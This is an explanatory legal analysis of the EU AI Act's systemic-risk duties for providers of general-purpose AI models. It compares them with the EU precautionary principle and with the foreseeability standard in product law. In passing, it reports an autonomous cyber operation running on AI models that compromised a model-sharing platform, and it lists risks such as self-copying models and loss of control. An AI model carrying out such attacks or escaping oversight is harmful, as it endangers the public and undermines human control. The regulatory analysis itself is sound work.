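# Scientific uncertainty and foreseeable harm in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties for general-purpose AI models

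## Which AI models and which duties are at issue?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It dates from 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its parts taking effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out the scale of risk used to regulate these systems. The Act bans nine practices, lays down detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as exam scoring or credit decisions, and imposes no requirements on most other systems. The question list on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk cites an estimate, made when the Act was first proposed, that about 85% of AI systems would carry no obligations.

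General-purpose AI models fall outside that scale and have their own chapter, Chapter V. A model is the trained component of an AI system and needs other parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it as a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a model, which generates its answers. Article 3(63), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), treats a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different downstream systems. Large models that generate text, images or video are typical examples. AI agents, which act on their environment as well as answering questions, usually contain at least one such model, so the Commission considers that the existing rules already cover them.

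Within this group, the Act singles out a small class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The class therefore changes as the technology advances. A model enters the class mainly by reaching a threshold of computing power used in training, or by a Commission decision.

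The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, so they cover American and Chinese developers as well as European ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

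### What the Act means by risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition applies throughout the Act, to a faulty exam-scoring tool as much as to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Neither part of the Act's definition of risk, probability or severity, requires that harm has already happened. An event that nobody has ever observed can be a risk if it has some probability. Someone must still estimate that probability, and some of the harms that worry regulators most have few or no past cases to count. Probability is therefore the harder part to establish, and it is where scientific uncertainty enters the law. The Act also gives no formula for combining probability and severity, so it does not settle how a very grave harm with a small and poorly known probability compares with a modest harm whose frequency is well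 measured.

### The four duties of Article 55

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic obligations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Article 55(1) adds the following four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

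- **Model evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it. The purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- **Assessment and mitigation.** The provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Those sources may lie in the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use.
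- **Incident reporting.** The provider must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also report possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure to an adequate level.

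These duties call for different kinds of evidence. Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The evaluation, assessment and cybersecurity duties apply to every model in the class, including one that has never harmed anyone.

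The second duty covers "possible" systemic risks, whereas the duty to evaluate models refers to systemic risks without that qualifier. The word would add little if it applied only to assessment, since nobody can assess a risk without first treating it as a possibility. But "assess and mitigate" share one grammatical object, so on a literal reading the provider must also mitigate risks that are still only possible. On a narrower reading, assessment filters the possibilities and the provider must mitigate only the risks that remain. The text of Article 55 does not specify which reading is correct.

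A "possible" risk must still, however, be a systemic risk, whose definition in Article 3(65) refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The words "reasonably foreseeable" apply to the four duties in Article 55 only through this definition. A provider must therefore reconcile the broad wording of the duty with the seemingly narrower wording of the definition.

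Article 55 also names development as a source of risk, yet Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping at that stage. The most likely reading is that the duties apply to a provider who brings a model to market, and that this provider must also consider risks from the development phase. The Commission's *General FAQ* extends the provider rules to models kept in-house if they are used in processes that are essential for supplying a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. If a company trains and tests an in-house model but never uses it in such a process, the rules seem not to apply.

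### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 is brief and gives little guidance on which tests a company should run. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the obligations of all general-purpose providers, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), that chapter commits signatories to writing a framework for managing systemic risks, identifying and analysing those risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, and sending the AI Office a report on each model before its release.

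The Code is voluntary and carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that it is presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Under the Code's own terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Commission could in principle find that a signatory that followed the Code faithfully had breached Article 55.

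A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not define "adequate". A provider can therefore lawfully stay out of the Code, but it still has the same four duties and must design its own method and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. The Commission will probably compare such a method with the Code, although nothing in Article 55 makes the Code a minimum.

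Most of the large Western developers signed. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets every obligation that applies to it.

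Outsiders will see only part of the resulting evidence. Article 55(3) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to the information that authorities obtain, including trade secrets. Under the Code, signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where this is necessary to reduce risk.

### The AI Office

Article 3(47) describes the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not legally a separate agency, and every reference to it in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so providers answer to it for their Article 55 duties, and national regulators have only a supporting role.

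The Office's fairly small staff must read the providers' risk assessments and decide whether the reasoning holds up, often on questions where specialists disagree. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 people in six teams, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The staff can ask a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for advice.

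### Timetable, and what changed in 2026

The duties became binding on providers a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them. During that year, the Commission could not investigate a breach, order corrective measures or impose fines.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply; models released from this date must comply |
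| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The amending regulation in the table is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among many other changes to the Act, it postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it left Article 55 and the definition of systemic risk unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the definition of risk is also unchanged. The version now in force is the consolidated text of 27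 July 2026. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* copies the opening chapter of that text from the EU's official database.

The legislators amended only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), on how the Commission deals with codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code by an implementing act, which is a formal, binding decision. It must now assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its view of the code's adequacy. The legislators explained in recital 41 that formal approval was unnecessary because such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. This confirms the modest status of the Code described above. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure has been removed. The sensible reading, which the recital supports, is that providers may rely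 on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The change has little effect on what providers must do. The start of enforcement matters more, because the Commission can now test in a real case how much evidence the duties require. Days before its enforcement powers began, an autonomous cyber operation running on OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Regulators therefore have a real cyberattack to examine, but no comparable event for some of the other risks. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that the AI Office should not wait for a major incident, or neglect biological risks or loss of control over AI merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

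Her advice assumes that the law lets the Commission require safeguards against a harm that has not yet happened and that science cannot yet measure well. The word "possible" in Article 55 gives that assumption some support, but how much depends on two questions. The first is whether the duties are precautionary in the EU law sense, meaning that they require protective action before a risk is fully proven. Prevention, by contrast, deals with risks whose existence and causes are already established. The second question is whether the law presumes harm once a model is capable enough or requires someone to show it first, and if so, whether the provider or the Commission must do so.

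## What makes a legal duty precautionary?

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union names the precautionary principle without defining it. Article 191(2), as reproduced on EUR-Lex, bases environmental policy on "the precautionary principle" and on the principle that "preventive action should be taken". The treaty thus lists precaution and prevention separately but leaves the EU institutions and courts to distinguish them. Janssen and van Asselt, in a book chapter on how the European courts handle the precautionary principle, observe that it has no single accepted definition. A test for the AI Act therefore has to come from the documents that guide the EU institutions in practice, mainly a Commission policy paper of 2000 and the judgments in two disputes, one about antibiotics in animal feed and the other about insecticides that harm bees.

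The principle has long applied beyond environmental policy. In 1998 the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to the ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, and according to *The precautionary principle under EU law*, the principle now comes up most often in public health. None of these cases concerned software, so whether it extends to a harm such as a cyberattack is a separate question, even though a recital of the Code of Practice refers to precaution.

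### Established risk, uncertain risk and conjecture

Precaution applies where scientists have good grounds to suspect a danger but cannot yet confirm that it exists or say how large it is, whereas prevention deals with established risks. EU law does not allow restrictions based on conjecture, meaning a danger that somebody can describe but that no scientific work supports.

The insecticide dispute that ended with the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) involved both an accepted risk and scientific uncertainty. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides after the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported high acute risks to honeybees, for instance from dust that drifts off treated seed during sowing. The judges treated it as agreed that a risk to individual bees goes together with a risk to the colony. But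 nobody knew how many bees a colony can lose before it fails, partly because such losses are hard to measure in the field. The judges accepted that the Commission could act without waiting for research to find that number.

The General Court (the EU's lower court) had to distinguish precaution from conjecture when it reviewed the Commission's restrictions on leaf sprays. EFSA had assessed only treated seeds and granules, so the Commission could restrict spraying only if it could reasonably assume that sprays posed similar risks. The court found the studies on whether the chemical travels down through the plant from the leaves too weak to support that assumption. But it accepted the argument that spray falls on the soil, where the roots take up the chemical and spread it through the plant. Without the soil argument, the ban on spraying would presumably have failed.

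Judges often call a measure "preventive" when it is precautionary in the sense used here, so the label alone does not reliably show which kind of measure it is.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

A casino does not know where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the probability of each number. It can multiply that probability by the payout to get its expected loss, the average it will lose over many spins. A regulator who suspects that a feed additive breeds resistant bacteria may not even know how likely the harm is. Economists often call the casino's position "risk" and the regulator's "uncertainty", but EU law uses "risk" for both.

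In its 2018 judgment on the insecticides, the General Court explained that an authority applying the precautionary principle usually cannot calculate precisely the costs of acting and of not acting, because they depend on unknown variables. If the authority knew all the consequences, it could decide on certainties and would not need the principle. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes this passage.

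Scientists routinely allow for milder uncertainty. When they set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical, for example, they add a safety factor, which is larger when the data are poorer. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) calls this a "prudential approach" and treats it as part of scientific assessment. The precautionary principle applies later, when officials decide what to do. It matters most when the data are too thin even for a safety factor, as when scientists suspect a cause but have not demonstrated it. A rule that only requires a safety margin is therefore not necessarily precautionary in the legal sense.

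### The Commission's guidance

The Communication is guidance and does not change the treaty or any legislation, but the General Court used it to assess the Commission's conduct in the insecticide case. Under the Communication, after someone identifies a potentially harmful effect, scientists evaluate it as completely as the data allow. They examine what could cause the harm, how severe it would be at different doses, who or what is exposed, and how likely and severe the harm would be overall. They also report what they do not know and which assumptions they used to fill the gaps.

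Officials decide whether to act only after that. The European Commission regards this as a political decision because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept. Officials may fund research, warn the public, restrict a product, ban it, or do nothing. They should not justify inaction on the grounds that cause and effect is unproven or that the risk has no numerical probability. They should also take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

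Under the Communication, any measure officials take must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with measures in similar fields. Officials must examine the benefits and drawbacks of both acting and doing nothing, and review the measure as the science develops. The measure cannot aim for zero risk, which the Commission says rarely exists.

### Pfizer and the bar on hypothetical risk

The General Court (then the Court of First Instance) tested these ideas on 11 September 2002, when it decided Pfizer's challenge to an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster (case T-13/99). *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts the dispute. Doctors used antibiotics of the same family to treat people, and the fear was that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans.

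The evidence was incomplete. Denmark banned the additive based on a veterinary report, which acknowledged that Danish doctors were not yet using this family of drugs and that there was no acute threat. The EU's own scientific committee found no immediate risk in Denmark and said a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee dismissed as adding nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still withdrew the EU authorisation, and Pfizer, the world's only producer of the additive, sued.

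The court ruled against Pfizer, holding that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious the effects would be. The precautionary principle would have no purpose if they had to wait for the harm to appear. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, based on the best available data and on expert advice that met standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The judges reasoned that the members of the institutions' own committee had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, so the institutions could depart from the committee's opinion if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific level.

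The institutions' evidence for the ban included three studies on the link between the additive and antibiotic resistance in humans, and scientists' observations of resistance worldwide. The court also gave weight to the gravity of the harm, which it described as virtually irreversible. This suggests that the minimum of evidence may be lower when the harm is graver, although the court did not state this as a formula.

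The court did not apply its own requirements very strictly. It accepted reports from other bodies on bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, although the institutions had never consulted the scientific committee about it. Segnana notes this leniency but defends the overall approach, arguing that scientists should not decide whether society accepts an uncertain risk. Judges also intervene only when there is a manifest error, so they can uphold a precautionary measure without endorsing the science behind it.

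### What the insecticide ruling added

The 2021 judgment confirmed that authorities may act before harm is proven and specified more exactly what evidence they need. To restrict an approved insecticide, the Commission needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still meets the approval criteria. Such doubt is much easier to establish than harm, and the Commission does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty, complete an exhaustive assessment or wait for studies already under way.

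Once the Commission has done so, the producer must show that the substance meets the criteria. The Court of Justice of the European Union based this requirement on the EU's pesticides regulation, under which producers must demonstrate compliance before they first get approval. The requirement does not automatically apply under a law without an approval stage.

The ban on use by amateur gardeners shows how such evidence can be enough without an estimate of probability. Neither side had established how likely amateurs were to misuse the products, but the judges considered it enough that the substances were highly toxic to bees and that a survey had found 34% of people read pesticide labels only sometimes or never.

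*EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (Insurance Journal, 2021) quotes a Bayer spokesperson's complaint that the verdict gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. That is nearly true of opening a review, which the regulation lets the Commission do at any time without further conditions. But a restriction requires new scientific or technical knowledge and evidence that meets the standard above.

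### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". This rules out one excuse for inaction but does not require anyone to act, and the words "cost-effective" leave room for other objections.

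Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, whoever promotes a product or activity must prove that it is safe before going ahead. EU law requires this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. The European Commission describes prior approval as one way of applying the principle, but declines to reverse the burden of proof as a general rule. According to the summary in EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger in most cases, and authorities may shift the burden to the producer only case by case.

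The general EU principle lies between these two versions. It goes further than Rio because it lets public authorities impose restrictions when the evidence is incomplete. It is weaker than the strong version because somebody must first provide that evidence, unless legislation has already placed the burden of proof on the producer.

### A five-part test

These sources yield five questions to ask of any legal duty or measure.

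1. Does uncertainty remain after a scientific evaluation? If the evaluation establishes the risk and its cause, the measure is preventive. If nobody has made an evaluation, there is no proper basis for precaution.
2. Is there a minimum of evidence? The suspicion must be more than conjecture, and in the pesticides cases the evidence must be solid enough to raise reasonable doubt about safety.
3. Does the law permit or require action before proof? A rule that applies only once harm has occurred, or once its cause is certain, fails this question.
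4. Who bears the burden of proof? The authority may have to justify its concern, or the producer may have to justify its confidence.
5. Is the response proportionate and open to review? Where several measures would work, the authority should choose the least restrictive, and it should revisit the choice as knowledge improves.

A measure is precautionary if it responds to scientific uncertainty, rests on a minimum of evidence and applies before harm is proven. The burden of proof determines how strong the precaution is. The Commission points out that proportionality limits every kind of risk regulation, so a proportionate duty could equally be preventive. Review is a better sign of precaution when the measure lasts for as long as the science is inconclusive, rather than until a fixed date.

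All the sources concern decisions by public authorities about particular products. When legislators place a continuing duty on companies, the same company may have to evaluate the risk, judge the evidence and choose the response. The test then has to cover both the legislators' decision to create the duty and what the duty requires of the company.

### An invented example

Suppose an activity could cause EUR 100 billion of harm, and scientists can say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 5%. A mitigation costing EUR 200 million would eliminate the risk. These figures are invented.

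At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is EUR 100 million, half the cost of the mitigation. At 5%, it is EUR 5 billion, or 25 times the cost. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the harm, EUR 200 million over EUR 100 billion, or 0.2%. Because this falls within the range of probabilities, expected value alone does not determine whether the mitigation is justified.

An analyst could decide by averaging over the range, but the result depends on how the analyst weights the probabilities, which the data do not determine. If every probability between 0.1% and 5% counts equally, the average is 2.55% and the expected loss is EUR 2.55 billion. If the weight is even on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as the step from 2% to 4%, the average falls to about 1.25% and the expected loss to EUR 1.25 billion. Both averages favour paying. Someone who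 considers only the two end points would refuse to pay only if they gave the 5% figure less than about a 2% chance of being right.

| Approach | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Prevention only | No ground for requiring the mitigation until somebody establishes the risk |
| Weak precaution | The company cannot refuse merely because the probability is uncertain, but may argue that the mitigation is not cost-effective |
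| EU precautionary principle | The authority may require the mitigation if the range rests on a scientific evaluation and no less restrictive measure works as well, and must review the decision later |
| Strong precaution | The company must prove that the activity is safe before going ahead, and will have to pay for the mitigation if it cannot |

Under the EU principle, the authority has a good case if the 5% comes from incomplete but serious studies. If somebody made the figure up, the risk is hypothetical, and the court ruled in Pfizer that a hypothetical risk cannot justify a measure. The authority also could not normally insist on the more expensive measure if a cheaper one, costing EUR 50 million, removed the danger just as well.

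### The risks of acting

The standard objection to precaution is that regulators consider the dangers of a product but ignore the dangers of restricting it. Bayer and its competitor Syngenta made this argument about the insecticides, warning that a ban would send farmers back to older chemicals, according to a news report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project.

Suppose that in the invented example the mitigation also delays a useful product, and the delay causes other harms with an expected cost of EUR 1 billion. The total cost of acting is then EUR 1.2 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. This is just below the logarithmic average of about 1.25%, so the case for acting almost disappears. The objection applies most forcefully to strong precaution, which requires the promoter to prove that the product is safe but doesn't require anyone to prove that going without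 it is safe.

The objection does not apply to the EU principle as written, because the Communication requires officials to compare the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. Proportionality also forbids measures whose disadvantages are disproportionate to their aim.

This comparison does not have to be detailed. The General Court held that the Commission only had to learn about the effects on both sides and take them into account, without a formal assessment or precise figures. Bayer objected that the Commission had relied on a four-point summary of an industry study. The Commission also acknowledged in an internal note that it had no complete overview of the alternative pesticides, which it would have needed to judge the warning about older chemicals. The Court of Justice of the European Union still dismissed the appeal. The rule that health outweighs economic interests does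 not help with this comparison when both the product and its replacement may be harmful.

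## What does "reasonably foreseeable" mean in the definition of systemic risk?

The four duties of Article 55 apply only to systemic risks, so the definition of that term determines which scientifically uncertain risks a provider must address. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, point (65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities, but not reach, propagation or reasonable foreseeability.

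### The conditions one by one

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk must be "specific" to these capabilities, but the definition leaves open how close the connection must be. On a strict reading, a risk counts only if weaker models do not pose it at all. That would exclude most discrimination and disinformation, which small models can also produce, yet the Act's recital 110 lists both. On a looser reading, a risk counts if advanced capabilities make it markedly worse. This fits the recital better, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities, which implies that weaker models can pose the same risks to a lesser degree.

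The phrase "significant impact on the Union market" is oddly commercial for a rule that covers weapons and blackouts. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the single market, which probably explains the wording. The phrase probably means that the harm must matter on a European scale. It can hardly mean purely commercial harm, since the definition also lists health, safety and rights.

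The value chain runs from the company that develops the model, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, takes the propagation clause to mean that a risk can spread through this whole chain and grow as it spreads. A fault in one company's chatbot would not qualify, whereas a dangerous ability in the underlying model might appear in every product built on it. The clause is harder to apply to a criminal who uses the model directly, because a single attack does not pass down any chain. But the ability behind the attack does, and the next attacker can get it from another product. Some reading that covers such attacks seems necessary, because the recital includes cyberattacks and weapons among the risks.

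### What the word "or" does

On its face, the definition allows a significant impact to come either from a model's reach or from its negative effects. If reach alone is enough, a provider cannot avoid the definition by showing that nobody could have foreseen the effects. Foreseeability matters only where the impact comes from negative effects. Even then, it is required only for harm that has not yet happened, because the definition also covers "actual" effects, including those nobody foresaw. Recital 97, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise justifies the duties by the models' "potential significantly negative effects".

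Reach can substitute for an effect on one of the listed interests, but there must still be some probability of harm, because a systemic risk is a risk in the Act's sense. A model with 300 million users and no way of hurting anyone would pose no systemic risk. By contrast, suppose that half of Europe's accounting software ran on one model, and a faulty update made it miscalculate sales tax. That would disrupt the market without obviously harming health, security or fundamental rights, and the number of businesses affected would make the disruption significant.

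Recital 110 partly supports both readings. It says that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, which suggests that reach aggravates a risk and is not a separate ground. But it also states that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects, so some must fall outside that description. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it. A cautious provider should therefore plan on the literal reading, under which reach can be enough.

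### How wide the definition reaches

Recital 110 names major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, and effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security. It adds the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, this time without the words "actual or reasonably foreseeable", perhaps because such content is already common. A longer list follows of dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". These include:

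- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction across "an entire city".

The words "so far" suggest that the legislators expected the list to grow. A provider can hardly argue that a harm on the list was unforeseeable, because the list has been in the Act since 2024.

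*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) adopts the definition in Article 3(65) and uses a search of the academic literature to identify risks that might fit it. Three researchers narrowed the 1,781 documents found to 86, from which the team drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to those risks. The categories include loss of control, security and warfare, but also environmental damage, concentration of power, failures of governance, irreversible changes to social norms, and large-scale harm to animals or to AI systems capable of suffering.

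The taxonomy is broad partly because of how the team compiled it. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal impact" in work on AI generally, included many documents that had not been peer reviewed, and based this first version on a rapid reading. They took no position on whether any of the risks was plausible. The taxonomy therefore shows what academics have described. If a published description were enough to make an effect reasonably foreseeable, the word "reasonably" would exclude almost nothing.

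The other conditions in Article 3(65) also shorten the list. Training a model uses a lot of electricity, which can harm the climate. But this harm is hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities, because it comes from the amount of computing and an inefficient model with mediocre abilities would cause it too. Animal welfare is not among the protected interests unless harm to animals counts as an effect on society as a whole. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers only the risks mentioned in the Act and sorts them into just four groups: disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack; effects on democratic processes; weapons and other serious threats to public health and safety; and harmful bias and discrimination.

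Uuk and colleagues also observe that systemic risks usually build up gradually, more like climate change than an accident. Two of the 50 sources of risk they list are difficulties of proof. Complexity makes it hard to trace harm to a model, and some harm is too subtle or slow to measure easily. A definition that required proof of cause and effect would exclude many of these risks until late. Under a foreseeability standard, it is enough that a competent provider could anticipate the effect.

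### Foreseeable does not mean likely

An effect is reasonably foreseeable if a competent provider could be expected to anticipate it with the knowledge available at the time. The standard is objective, so a provider that never considered cyberattacks cannot defend itself by saying that one came as a surprise. If a provider releases a model in March, the Commission should judge that release by what competent people could know in March, even if the danger looks obvious afterwards.

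Foreseeability is different from probability. Engineers can foresee a flood that would overtop a dam only once in a thousand years. Conversely, a drug's side effect may strike one patient in ten and still be unforeseeable if no test available at the time would have revealed it. A harm can therefore fall under Article 3(65) without anyone estimating its probability. The provider assesses the harm's probability and severity at the next stage, and the Code uses foreseeability again when the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable.

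In practice, whether a harm is reasonably foreseeable will depend partly on its probability, since few people think it reasonable to plan for something they regard as practically impossible. The word "reasonably" thus excludes dangers that people can only imagine, much as the court in Pfizer excluded conjecture. But the court required a scientific assessment, while Article 3(65) specifies no type of evidence, so consistent warnings from engineers who run power stations might make a harm foreseeable even if nobody had published a study of it.

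### The same phrase in product law

For AI systems, Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. For example, a landlord who chooses tenants with a program meant for sorting job applications is using it outside its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no comparable purpose against which to judge misuse. This may be why Article 3(65) applies "reasonably foreseeable" to a model's effects and not to the way people use it.

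Ordinary product law judges safety by how a product is used. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* (2023), a product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Manufacturers must consider, for example, that a child may swallow an object that looks like food. Where the nature of the product requires it, they must also consider "malicious third parties" who interfere with it. Those implementing the regulation must take account of the precautionary principle, a requirement found in neither Article 3(65) nor Article 55 of the AI Act.

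The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) governs compensation after a product, including software, has caused damage. It will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Courts will have to consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" when they decide whether it is defective. The directive's recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Beyond intended and ordinary use, they limit the phrase to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

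The word "lawful" in that recital excludes crimes, so attacking a power grid with the help of a model would not count as reasonably foreseeable use. The product safety regulation does cover malicious outsiders, but only when they attack the product itself, for example by hacking a baby monitor, and not when they use the product to attack something else. Recital 110 of the AI Act, by contrast, expressly includes "intentional misuse". "Reasonably foreseeable" must therefore cover more in Article 3(65) than it does in product liability.

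Earlier drafts of the two product laws were closer to the AI Act than the adopted versions. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)346* shows that the Commission's product safety proposal covered foreseeable conditions of "use or misuse", and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows similar wording in its liability proposal. The legislators dropped "misuse" from the relevant article of both laws. A provider that relied on the adopted product laws to decide what is foreseeable could overlook criminals, who account for much of the danger from a capable model.

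### Whose knowledge counts

Product liability law is more helpful on the question of knowledge. Under the new directive, as under the one it replaces, a producer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice interpreted this defence in 1997, in a case between the Commission and the United Kingdom. BIICL's case summary *Commission v UK* explains the Commission's complaint that the British statute judged producers by the standard precautions of their own industry. The court dismissed the complaint because nothing showed that British courts would interpret the statute this way, but it confirmed that the test is objective.

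*Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)* states that the relevant knowledge includes "the most advanced level of such knowledge", whatever the industry. BIICL adds that the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation, so an unpublished finding in a competitor's laboratory would presumably not count.

This defence applies only by analogy, because it concerns defects that have already caused damage, while Article 55 governs what a provider must look for in advance. The most advanced knowledge in a field is also more than one would normally expect of a competent company. But that gap may be small for companies that develop the most capable models, because Article 55 already requires them to test with state-of-the-art methods.

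These companies also know things that nobody else does, especially the results of their own tests. If only public knowledge counted, a provider whose testers had found a dangerous ability could call the resulting harm unforeseeable because nobody had published the finding. A standard based only on what the provider actually knew would give it a reason not to test. A workable standard should therefore include accessible expert knowledge, whatever the provider has actually found out, and whatever the tests required by Article 55 would have shown. The European Union's liability directive addresses the same imbalance in knowledge between manufacturers and the people they injure. A claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect has to show only that the defect is likely.

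The relevant date can also change. Under the European Union's directive, the defence also depends on knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by being able to update it. By the same logic, a company that runs a model on its own servers should keep up with new findings about what such models can do. Article 55 is consistent with this, since it also covers risks from a model's use.

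### The kind of harm or its exact route

A provider may foresee that its model could help to cause a blackout without foreseeing how. Article 3(65) applies the words "reasonably foreseeable" to negative effects and does not mention how they come about, which suggests that foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. Under a comparable rule in the liability directive, the court presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". That rule concerns proof of causation, not foresight, but it also depends on the kind of damage rather than every step that led to it.

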